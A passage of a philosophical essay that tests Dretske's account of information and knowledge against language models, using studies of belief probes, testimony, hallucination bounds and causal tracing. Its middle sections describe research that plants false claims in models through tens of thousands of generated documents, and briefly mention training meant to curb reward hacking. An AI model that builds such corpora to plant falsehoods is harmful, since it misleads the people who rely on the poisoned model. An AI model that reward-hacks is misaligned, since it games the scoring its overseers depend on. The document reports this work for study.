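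The state may instead have the job of indicating truth and have failed at it, as the child's did when she called an aeroplane a bird. Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, raised a version of this difficulty against Dretske in 1984. If the child would have called a passing aeroplane a bird even during her lessons, her structure might mean "bird or aeroplane", in which case she made no mistake. One wrong answer can't settle this, but a pattern of answers helps more. If a state follows popularity whenever popularity and truth differ, it probably doesn't have the job of indicating truth. It also helps to know what the training corrected, since a parent who heard the child call an aeroplane a bird would have told her that it wasn't one.

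### Facts or text?

A language model also learns by correction, but pretraining corrects it towards whatever people wrote, whether or not it is true. This is like the parent praising the child for calling an aeroplane a bird whenever the neighbours call it one.

Hofweber and colleagues concluded that models that have only been pretrained generally don't have beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world. They argued that a false belief is defective, whatever its other benefits. Imagination is different, since someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake. In pretraining, a state does well if it helps to predict text. A simple but inaccurate picture of the world might do this best, and it would not be defective by that standard.

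Herrmann and Levinstein reject the related argument that a model which only predicts text can't really know anything. They reply that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but we still track the truth in some areas. This doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues, who agree that accurate representations can help with prediction but deny that this makes truth the standard for those representations. It does challenge their argument, because if a state can't have the job of indicating facts when it does so only as a means to something else, it is hard to see how evolution could have given human perception that job. We accept this kind of job for organs, since we say the heart's job is to pump blood although natural selection preserved hearts only because pumping blood helps animals survive and reproduce.

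A state in a language model could have the function of indicating facts and help predict text by doing so. Whether any state has this function depends on what made it useful in training. To complete "The capital of France is", a model needs only to register what people usually write next. But if a suspect in a detective story lies about where he spent the evening and a later chapter exposes him, a model can predict both passages better by tracking where he was separately from what he says. Similarly, when honest, mistaken and dishonest writers all describe a real event, it helps to track what happened separately from what they write. So pretraining could produce states whose function is to indicate facts, but this argument doesn't show that it has.

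Later training can produce beliefs more directly. Hofweber and colleagues think that a model's states can become beliefs if developers reward truthful answers, connect the model to a camera, or deliberately select its training texts for their truth. They acknowledge that human raters may only be rewarding answers that match the raters' own beliefs. It is also unclear which process should count as giving a state its function. Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that pretraining and later tuning have different objectives, and that it is uncertain whether learning from examples in a prompt should count too. If tuning can change a state's function, the same pattern of activations might be a belief after tuning but not before.

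### Dretske's doubts about computers

In *Machines and the mental*, a 1985 address, Dretske held that even the most sophisticated computers of his time lacked something essential to rational agents. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, summarises this as a difference in principle between people, who can respond to the meaning of symbols, and animals and machines, which respond only to the symbols themselves. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske argued that computers don't truly deal in numerical information, because symbols must have some relevance for whatever manipulates them. A pocket calculator, for example, displays 12 when someone adds 7 and 5 because of how its circuits respond to electrical states. The fact that those states stand for numbers matters to the user but makes no difference to how the circuits respond.

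Beckermann objected that a symbol doesn't affect people merely by having a meaning either, and that some fact about the person affects their behaviour instead. This seems right, since ink acts on the eye by its shape and colour, whatever the words mean. If so, people must differ from calculators in some other way.

Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) suggests that the difference lies in how the parts came to be connected. A rat, for example, might learn to press a lever when a light comes on, because pressing it while the light is on brings food. Before training, the brain state that indicates the light is on has no particular effect on the rat's paws. After training, it makes the rat press the lever, and it has this effect because it indicated the light. A state that came and went at random would not have acquired this effect. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state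 to guide behaviour because of what it indicates, and so has given it the function of indicating that the light is on. The state can then misrepresent, as when something else sets it off in the dark. In a passage quoted in Egan's *How to think about mental content*, Dretske says that a system's power to get things right is "something approximating meaning" only if the system can also get them wrong.

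A thermostat doesn't meet this condition. An engineer connected its metal strip to the heating switch because the strip's shape indicates the temperature, so the engineer's purposes explain the connection. Dretske also excluded inborn reflexes. Natural selection explains why animals with a certain wiring are common, but it doesn't connect the parts of an individual animal in response to what that animal's states indicate.

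A trained language model resembles the rat more than the thermostat. Engineers choose the texts and the penalty, but the training algorithm connects particular states to particular outputs by correcting the model's own errors. Dretske's doubts therefore have less force against language models than against calculators, though this extends his account in a way he might have resisted. The rat was hungry and got fed, whereas adjusting a model's weights doesn't satisfy any obvious need of the model's. If symbols can matter only to something with needs, a language model may still lack what Dretske thought computers lacked.

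### Tests for belief in language models

The simplest proposed test uses only a model's answers. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in attributing a belief that P to a model that consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when asked directly. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure the answers' accuracy and logical coherence. Among models from the French company Mistral, those tuned to follow instructions did about as well as those that were only pretrained. Tuning for instructions isn't the same as tuning for truth, but the result illustrates a limit of the method, which is that two models can give equally good answers even if, by the standard of Hofweber and colleagues, only one of them has beliefs.

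Hofweber and colleagues also proposed a measure of how strongly a model believes something. Ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to every form of assent ("yes", "yeah", "indeed"), then do the same for every form of dissent. The strength of the belief is:

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

If a model gives forms of "yes" a total probability of 0.72, forms of "no" 0.08 and evasive replies the remaining 0.20, its credence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. The formula measures only the beliefs a model reveals. As its inventors say, it won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

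Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. An experimenter can pay people to bet on what they believe, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and alter all of the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling such a state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

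- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and survive rewording, so that a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false. Some probes that did well on plain statements failed when the word "not" appeared.
- **Uniformity.** Researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whether the sentence is about cities or numbers.
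- **Use.** The model should draw on the state to produce its output. Suppose researchers change the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends a newspaper to someone going out in the rain. This is evidence of use.

Dretske's account doesn't require uniformity, which Herrmann and Levinstein call a pragmatic standard. A model that marked truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers might have beliefs that we would find hard to read. The use standard comes closest to Dretske's idea of recruitment, but it leaves out how a state came to have its role. Changing a state shows that it guides the output now, but doesn't show that training gave it this role because of what it indicated. To show that, researchers would have to follow the state and its effects through training.

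Some philosophers have set conditions for representation, which is less demanding than belief. Harding asks whether a pattern of activations carries information about a property, whether the model uses that information in its task, and whether the pattern could misrepresent the property. One of her examples is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state of the model can be wrong about parts of speech.

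Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts a state as a representation only if it carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who can only use it to mop up milk. Yetman argues that language models have such representations, but leaves open whether any of them are beliefs and whether they represent the world or only text. He also doesn't include a condition about misrepresentation, which Dretske thinks separates belief from mere information.

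Harding and Yetman also use "information" in a weaker sense than Dretske. They mean mutual information, the average amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is what remains once Y is known. Yetman's test requires only that H(X) be greater than H(X | Y). The memos from the employees who protected Barbara easily pass, although a memo naming Herman left open who had been chosen. A test for representation can allow this because beliefs can be false, but a state that passes may still not carry information in Dretske's sense.

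*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) draws on Dretske's distinction between carrying information and representing, and argues that representing requires more than a statistical connection. A system's operations must be sensitive to what a state is about, not merely to the state's position in a space of statistical or grammatical relations. Taken literally, this requirement is open to Beckermann's objection. A state of a neural network has its effects through its numerical values, just as a brain state has its effects through its physical properties, so neither the network nor the brain responds to content directly. The requirement makes more sense if we ask, following Dretske (1988), whether those values came to have their effects because of what they indicated.

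None of these tests settles whether language models have beliefs in Dretske's sense. On his definition, a model can know that Paris is the capital of France only if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate such facts, which would be wrong if the capital were elsewhere, and which guides the model's answer. If only models trained to be truthful have such states, then only those models could know anything. If no model has them, then no model knows anything, though people may still learn a great deal from models, as they do from a dictionary.

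## Does training text carry information about the facts it states?

Language models learn mostly from testimony, which in philosophy covers any case of people telling others things, in speech or in writing. Guidebooks, court reports and strangers' comments under news stories are all testimony. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, information can have caused that belief only if testimony carried the information.

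Dretske's condition on testimony follows from his general view of evidence. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* quotes a 2005 passage in which he wrote that we can learn things from people, but "only from people who wouldn't say it unless it were true". He compared relying on someone who might be lying to relying on the odds in a lottery. In both cases, a person could have the same grounds and be wrong.

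The condition applies to a particular statement, not to the speaker's character. A man who lies about his age may be dependable on the capital of France, because he has no reason to lie about it. If an honest woman repeats every rumour she hears, those statements fail the condition, because she would make them whether or not they were true.

### Speakers who don't know what they tell us

In *Conveying Information* (2000), the philosopher Peter Graham argued that a listener can learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it, as long as the speaker's words carry the information to the listener. Dretske's twins can illustrate this. A neighbour who can't tell Jimmy from Johnny sees one of them come in and tells you that Jimmy is home. The neighbour doesn't know this, because it could have been Johnny. But if you have just spoken to Johnny on the phone and he is abroad, the remark leaves only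 one possibility for you, so you learn from it that Jimmy is home.

Jennifer Lackey, who also works on testimony, described speakers who don't believe what they say. A schoolteacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but believes she has a duty to teach the approved syllabus, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argued that the pupils can come to know this from her. An information-based account explains why. The teacher says it because it is in the syllabus, and it is in the syllabus because of what biologists found. In another case, a woman mistakes every deer for a horse, and a compulsion to lie makes her report every apparent horse as a deer. Her reports of deer are reliable, even though she means each one as a lie.

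Much training text doesn't express anyone's belief. Timetables, weather bulletins and sports results often come from a database, and some web pages come from other language models. On Graham's view, such text can still carry information as long as the words depend on the facts. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a language model also differs from an ordinary listener, because it inherits the products of testimony without taking part in an exchange in which one person trusts another to answer for what they say. This difference isn't a problem for Dretske, who doesn't treat trust as essential to learning from others. He asks only whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it had been false.

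### How much do agreeing pages add?

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and pages on the subject give the right one 90% of the time. After reading one page, we can give its answer a probability of 0.9. Now suppose three pages agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or 0.729, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.001. Their agreement rules out everything else, so:

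P(the answer is right | three independent pages agree) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001) ≈ 0.9986

If two of the pages are copies of the third, they would match it whatever it contained, so the probability stays at 0.9.

Neither figure is 1. Each further independent page multiplies the odds in favour of the answer by nine, so seven of them reduce the chance of error to about one in 4.8 million. That is smaller than the chance of winning Dretske's million-ticket lottery, but some chance of error remains however many such pages there are, so they would never carry the information.

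A small chance of error isn't in itself a reason to ignore that chance, so channel conditions can help only if they concern the circumstances in which people wrote the pages. Suppose four in five pages come from writers who look the answer up in a dependable source, and the rest from writers who toss a coin. Half of the coin-tossers are right by luck, so 90% of all pages are right. If we hold fixed that a given writer looked the answer up, her page carries the information, but a coin-tosser's page with the same words does not.

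But holding that fixed is hard to justify when the reader meets both kinds of page and can't tell them apart. Dretske counted even Johnny's rare early return as a relevant alternative, and pages written by coin-tossers are more common than that, at a fifth of the total.

For the capital of France, a better candidate for the signal is the whole body of text that treats Paris as the capital. We don't need to assume that each writer was careful. We can instead hold fixed that diplomats, journalists and railway companies would notice and publicly correct a widespread mistake about where the French government sits. This has long been true, and we can adopt it as a condition before we see what result it gives. Under that condition, so much text treating Paris as the capital, in so many contexts, wouldn't exist unless Paris were the capital. A few careless pages don't change this.

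Many other facts don't meet this condition. Websites copy witty sayings from one another along with the supposed author's name, and hardly anyone suffers if the name is wrong. A thousand pages that credit a joke to Mark Twain may carry no more information about who made it than the earliest one does.

### Facts that appear once

An obituary can carry information about a person's birthday even if the date appears nowhere else, when its writer took the date from a birth certificate. It is less clear whether a model trained on that one mention, among billions of sentences, would later give an answer based on it or just a guess.

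Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analysed facts of this kind mathematically. Birthdays are arbitrary, in the sense that no pattern in other facts allows a model to work them out. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a model will be wrong after pretraining, even if its training text contains no errors. The limit is roughly the share of training examples whose question comes up exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect wrong answers on at least about 20% of birthdays. In full, with probability of at least 99%:

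error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of examples that appear only once, m is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities can differ from the frequencies in its training text. If s is 0.2, N is 100 million and δ is 0, the limit is about 0.18.

The number of facts stated only once is used to estimate how many facts the text never states. This relies on an idea Alan Turing worked out, that if many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared yet. The errors come from questions about those missing facts, which a calibrated model will answer anyway, and not from questions about the facts stated once. The theorem therefore allows a model to have stored the date in the obituary, and to know it.

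A model may give a stored date and an invented one with the same confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Even if the model had happened to give the right day, its answer would have been a guess, like the schoolboy's about Paris.

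The limit does not apply to a model that answers "I don't know" whenever it has no basis for an answer, and later training could in principle produce such a model. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such answers, since nine of the ten they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the analysis, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once. Training text mentions many books and articles repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing references to such works, so those errors need another explanation.

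### Facts that appear nowhere

Documents can together imply facts that none of them states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to predict their distances and directions from other places. One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km. No document revealed which city it was, and the researchers used only places at least 2,000 km away so that a close neighbour wouldn't reveal it. They also added small random errors so that the model couldn't match the distances to memorised figures.

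Treutlein and colleagues trained ten versions of the model, on 5,045 examples per city, and then asked which city a code name stood for, which country it was in and what people ate there. Without writing out any reasoning, the models consistently beat a baseline that used the same questions with the code names shuffled. The researchers still describe the ability as unreliable across their tasks, and it failed on some harder ones.

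No single document in this experiment carries the information that City 50337 is Paris. An exact distance from Sydney places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second place usually leaves two points, and a distance from a third usually decides between them. Rough distances narrow the options more slowly, but there are only so many large cities. A body of text can therefore carry information that none of its parts carries, at least for a receiver that knows where Sydney is. The amendment to Dretske's definition that Maloney's case suggested applies here, so the model has to know where the familiar cities are and can't merely have guessed.

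The experiment also comes close to changing a fact to see whether a model's answers change, which isn't feasible for the capital of France. Treutlein and colleagues decided what the facts would be, wrote text that depended on them and trained the model on it. They used five cities and changed the code names between versions, and the models' answers tended to change accordingly. This is good evidence that a fact can affect a model's answers through text that never states it, although here the fact was only what a made-up name stood for.

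In another task, the researchers trained models on the results of individual coin flips, and the models could then report whether a coin was biased. This case is harder to fit to Dretske's definition. Even a fair coin can produce a long run of heads, so the flips never make it certain that a coin is biased. It is hard to think of a circumstance we could hold fixed that would rule out such a run without assuming the answer.

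### Claims that researchers plant

In all these cases, the facts had some influence on the text. Researchers have also trained models on text written to make false claims look true. For *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) chose 24 such claims. Some were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to a rival league in 2022. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and used another model to turn the description into 40,000 news articles, textbook pages and other documents. Then they trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

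The resulting beliefs, if that is what they are, were often robust. One planted claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested such claims indirectly, for example by asking the models to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and had another model argue with them for four turns. Most of the planted claims survived these tests, but the absurd ones were more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

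Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, using probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. The probes mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test, the researchers planted 20 true and 20 false claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events.

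All 40,000 documents for a claim come from one description, so they should be counted as copies, but training doesn't seem to discount them as such. Slocum and colleagues found that training repeatedly on fewer documents worked about as well for the more plausible claims. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. More varied documents did make a claim spread further into related questions. In ordinary text, variety is a rough sign that writers learned something separately, but here it came only from varying the instructions for writing the documents.

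These experiments took models that had already finished pretraining and trained them on documents that all agreed. As Slocum and colleagues note, other research suggests that models can learn to favour sources that look reliable. So the results show only that a model can come to accept a claim strongly without any independent reports of it, not that pretraining has the same effect whether reports are independent or copied.

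Later work has extended the method with mixed results. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They measured how often its answers followed the claim without mentioning the tag. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the rate on simple questions about claims it hadn't trained on rose from 0.09 before this training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. In a model with 27 billion weights, the rate never rose above 0.2, because that model usually mentioned where the claim came from.

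Planted claims may also fail to affect how a model behaves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep a model that later learned to reward hack from misbehaving more widely, but they didn't prevent this.

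### Can a planted truth be knowledge?

A trainer could take claims from a list without checking them and write training documents to plant one that happens to be true, such as the year Roman engineers finished a certain bridge. The model could pass every test that Slocum and colleagues devised and still not know the date by Dretske's definition. The trainer would have produced the same documents if the date had been wrong, so they carry no information about the bridge, however many there are.

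Slocum and colleagues, however, chose 20 of the claims they planted because they were true, to compare them with the false ones. If one of these had been false, they wouldn't have put it in that group. The documents stating these claims could therefore carry information, provided the researchers had good sources, and the model could know what the documents state. Yet the indifferent trainer might use the same procedure and leave the model in a similar internal state. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to find out why somebody chose the claim.

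The answer is less clear if the trainer plants a truth that the model had already learned from good sources. Suppose the claim is that bakers usually bake cakes at 350°F. The original texts might have been enough to produce the belief, but the planted documents would now produce it without them. This resembles Lipson and Savitt's case in which information is a sufficient backup cause of a belief. If the trainer had picked 450°F, the model would probably have accepted that, as the model in the experiment did. Its belief now seems to depend more on the trainer's choice than on what bakers do, which is a reason to deny that it still knows the claim. But Dretske never said exactly when information sustains a belief, so his definition doesn't settle whether the model still knows.

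### What happens to the model's other beliefs?

If Dretske was right about the gullible man and the elephants, a planted falsehood needn't deprive a model of the rest of its knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger report a side effect of training on false claims that gives some reason to doubt this. They asked models whether 24 real things, such as the Irrawaddy River, and 24 they had made up, such as the Ondari River, were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave the made-up things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. In 25 versions of the model, each trained on documents about a single false claim, the average was 0.343. The average for the real things rose only from 0.946 to 0.963.

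If the models answered "real" as often as these probabilities suggest, and half the things asked about were real, the share of "real" answers that were correct would fall from about 99% to about 74%. Anyone who assesses the whole channel, as with the memo about Nancy, would have to say that the altered models no longer know that the Irrawaddy exists.

On Dretske's 1981 view, the models may still know this about the Irrawaddy, but only if what they learned about it still produces their answer. If training made them ready to accept any name that sounds like a river, they are like someone so eager for company that any knock would have convinced them they had a visitor. The steady figure for real things fits either explanation.

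The gullible man also had an advantage over a model trained only on text, because he saw the elephants for himself. All of the model's evidence comes from text, the source it is gullible about. On Dretske's condition, the model can still learn from a writer who wouldn't have written something unless it were true, even if it would have believed a liar just as readily. Its knowledge therefore depends almost entirely on who wrote its training text and why.

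### Facts that change after training

Some texts carried information when people wrote them but no longer do, because the facts may have changed since. Suppose a football club has a 30% chance of replacing its manager in any given year. If a report naming the manager was certainly correct a year ago, the probability that the same person is still in charge is 0.7, and for a two-year-old report it is 0.49. The manager's staying in the job can't be a channel condition, unlike the location of France's capital, so the model doesn't know who manages the club now, even if its answer happens to be right.

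The model can also be right about a fact that has changed and then changed back. Suppose the club dismisses its manager after the model's training ends, then rehires her. The model names her throughout, so its answer becomes false and then true again. But the reports it learned from are about her first appointment, and they would have been the same if the club had hired somebody else instead of rehiring her.

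Reynolds distinguishes derivative from live answerability to the facts. Over the years, people have compared statements with the facts and corrected many that were wrong. If the effects of those corrections survive in the training text and then in the weights, past facts still constrain the model's answers, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. Live answerability requires that a new mismatch between an answer and the facts be able to affect what the system produces now. Once the weights are fixed, a model that works without any outside source can have only derivative answerability.

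Reynolds adds that it isn't enough for past text to have shaped the model. Propagandists also revise what they write, but to fit the party line. Revision also made the documents that Slocum and colleagues produced more consistent with the planted claim. A model trained on such text inherits the effects of revision that the facts didn't guide. Reynolds's point is close to Dretske's condition on testimony, although Reynolds isn't defining knowledge and treats answerability as a matter of degree.

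Dretske doesn't require live correction. Someone who reads this morning that a minister is in office, and then spends the day in a cellar without a phone, can still know it in the afternoon if ministers don't normally leave within hours. Live correction becomes important when we can no longer assume that things have stayed the same. A web search or a measuring instrument can then supply new information, but Reynolds lists five things that a system needs before it can actually correct itself:

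- The relevant change in the facts must reach it.
- It must be able to register that its answer doesn't match.
- The check must not simply repeat the original error.
- The mismatch must be specific enough to show what needs changing.
- The system must be able to improve its answer in time.

A search engine that returns last season's page about the football club fails the first of these, even though it has technically consulted a source. A thermometer fails the last if a separate monitor correctly warns of faults but everyone ignores the warnings.

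The distinction between inherited and live constraint follows from how these systems work, but Reynolds also makes an untested prediction. In a medical system, for example, adding a search tool should mainly help with questions that published guidelines answer, and adding a measuring instrument should mainly help with questions about the patient's present condition. Reynolds concedes that a simpler account, based only on what information each tool supplies, could predict the same pattern.

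Even a successful correction may last for only one conversation. If a user tells the model that the club has a new manager, the model can use the right name until that conversation ends. In the next one, it will have only its old weights to rely on unless the system has stored the correction and loads it.

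## What inside the model produces a correct answer?

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, correctly completes "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy". *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the answers that the model may have based on how a name sounds. The training texts may well carry the information that Angeli was Italian. But if any Italian-sounding name would have produced the same answer, that information didn't cause it, and the model is like the listener who was so eager for company that any knock would have convinced him.

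### The name and the person

The name "Giuseppe Angeli" can influence a model's answer in two ways. It sounds Italian, and it picks out a particular man about whom the model may have stored something during training. Someone with an Italian-sounding name is likely to be Italian, but many people with such names are American or Argentine. The sound therefore doesn't carry the information that Angeli was Italian, because Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1. For the model to know his nationality, the name has to activate a trace of what the training texts stated about him, and that trace has to produce the answer "Italy".

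This suggests an experiment like the one with the coded knock. We could train two copies of a model on the same texts, except that every text about Angeli in the second set describes him as Austrian. If the second copy answers "Austria", the answer depends on what the texts state about him. If it still answers "Italy", the answer depends on something else, probably his name.

Training a large model twice to test one answer would be very expensive, but Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, ran a related experiment on small models and invented people. They wrote profiles of 20,000 people, with details such as birthplace and employer, and controlled how far a surname determined a detail. Take birthplace. With probability ρ it was the place assigned to the surname, and otherwise a random choice from n places. So:

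P(birthplace matches surname | surname) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 places, this comes to 0.901. The surname then makes the birthplace very likely but does not carry the information. A model that had learned the rule could know someone's birthplace from their surname alone only if ρ were 1.

Wang and colleagues trained models of up to a billion weights on 50 different descriptions of each person in half of this group, and also trained them to answer "I don't know" when asked about people not described in training. As ρ increased, the models gave that answer less often when they should have. They also gave fewer correct answers about the people who were described, and larger models did no better. Relying on surnames can apparently interfere with recall even of facts that appeared 50 times in training.

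Names may matter less in ordinary use. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares invented names with common real ones in five languages and finds no systematic effect on recall. That result is for questions that reach a fact indirectly through context, so it doesn't rule out an effect when someone asks directly about Angeli.

### How researchers first located facts

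Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely. She then restores the original activations at one place in the network at a time and records how much the probability of "Paris" recovers. If it recovers a lot, the activations at that place help produce the answer.

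A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in values from other words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word separately. Meng and colleagues found that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers had a large effect on the model's answer at the last word of the subject's name, and concluded that the model looks up stored facts there. They then changed the weights in one of these feed-forward parts so that the model said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. Its answers to reworded questions usually changed too.

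According to Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Hase and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model had stored the original fact where the researchers made the change.

The second correction is that many of the correct answers may not have been recall. Meng and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly, and treated the answers as recall. Saynova and colleagues rechecked these prompts and found that only about 478 of the answers looked like recall of the exact fact, while 510 showed signs of a shortcut. In 335 of those 510 cases, the wording may have been enough, as when a sentence states that an athlete plays "the sport of ice" and leaves the model to add "hockey". In 155 the shortcut was a person's name, as with Angeli, and in 20 it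 was both. Eight prompts contained the word "not", so the supposedly correct answer made the sentence false.

### Recall, heuristics and guesses

To test whether the model could guess a person's nationality from their name, Saynova and colleagues had it complete sentences like "Giuseppe Angeli is a common name in the following country:". They marked an answer as possibly based on the name if the country the model had already given as the person's nationality was among its ten most likely completions.

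They used this and similar tests to collect separate examples of recall, heuristics (rules of thumb, such as going by the surname) and guesses for GPT-2 XL and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They then prevented the last word of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, from drawing on the subject's name. The table gives the approximate results for GPT-2 XL.

| Type of answer | How Saynova and colleagues chose examples | Example | Largest fall in the answer's probability without access to the name |
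|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct answers about fairly well-known subjects, stable across at least five phrasings, with no sign of a shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" Singapore | 80% |
| Heuristic | Answers about invented subjects, stable across at least five phrasings, with one kind of shortcut | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" Japan | Little or none |
| Guess | Answers about obscure subjects that appeared for only one phrasing | "Joseph Clay was originally from" Ohio | 40% |

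Causal tracing reproduced the earlier pattern clearly for exact recall, but not for heuristics or guesses. Yet when Saynova and colleagues mixed the three types in roughly equal numbers, the pattern still appeared in the average. So Meng and colleagues may well have been right about how models recall facts, but an average over their prompts couldn't show that any particular answer came from recall.

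Saynova and colleagues also trained a small classifier to identify the type of an answer from its tracing results. With ordinary prose included as a fourth type, the classifier was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 XL, compared with 25% for guessing. This is good evidence that the types differ inside the model, but weaker evidence about any single answer, because the classifier misclassified 52 of 250 examples of exact recall as heuristics.

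The comparison is also limited because all the heuristic examples concern invented subjects and all the recall examples concern real ones, so some of the difference may come from how familiar the names are. Saynova and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully explain one result. If the sound of "Hirashima Hideyoshi" produces "Japan", hiding the name should make that answer much less likely, but for heuristics based on names the probability fell only slightly.

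Saynova and colleagues deliberately left out well-known Italians with Italian-sounding names, because recall and the surname lead to the same answer. This is the most awkward omission, and such cases must be very common in everyday use.

### Does the model recognise the name?

Checking whether the model recognises Angeli at all might settle the matter. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals that seem to register whether a model recognises something. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many components of which only a few are active at once, and looked for components that were active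 almost exclusively for known things or for unknown ones. One component was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan".

These components affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component, the smaller model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" component, it made up details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The components seem to work partly by controlling attention. When the "unknown" component is strong, the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about a subject attend less to the subject's name.

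If the "unknown" component is active for Angeli and the model still answers "Italy", it is probably relying on his name. Even if the model recognises him, it may have stored only that he was a painter and still infer his nationality from his surname. Ferrando and colleagues also admit that lucky guesses may have put some names in the wrong group. A model that guesses two facts correctly from a player's name would count as knowing him.

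Misspelling a name is a less reliable test than the "Michael Joordan" example suggests. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that three language models regularly took slightly misspelled names of public figures to refer to the real people. The study therefore also compares each real name with invented ones, measuring how much more often the model gives the answer that fits its memory when it sees the real name. This comparison would work well for Angeli if the invented names also sounded Italian. If the model answered "Italy" 96% of the time for his name and 95% of the time for the invented names, there would be little evidence that anything it stored about him affects its answer.

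### When the model remembers the wrong thing

Even if the model draws on something it has stored about Angeli, it may not be his nationality. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model may name Chicago as his birthplace because texts often mention him together with that city. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied such errors by asking two models 12,293 questions and measuring how much each answer's probabilities shifted when they blocked attention to the subject's name. If the shift for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to a learned association with the subject. By this measure, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 wrong answers based on associations and 7,381 other wrong answers.

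Inside the model, errors based on associations looked much like correct recall. Methods that detect errors from a model's internal states scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on these errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on other errors. Some of the similarity comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the answers, since they selected these errors for their dependence on the name. But they found the same similarity when they directly disturbed the activations for the name and for the last word.

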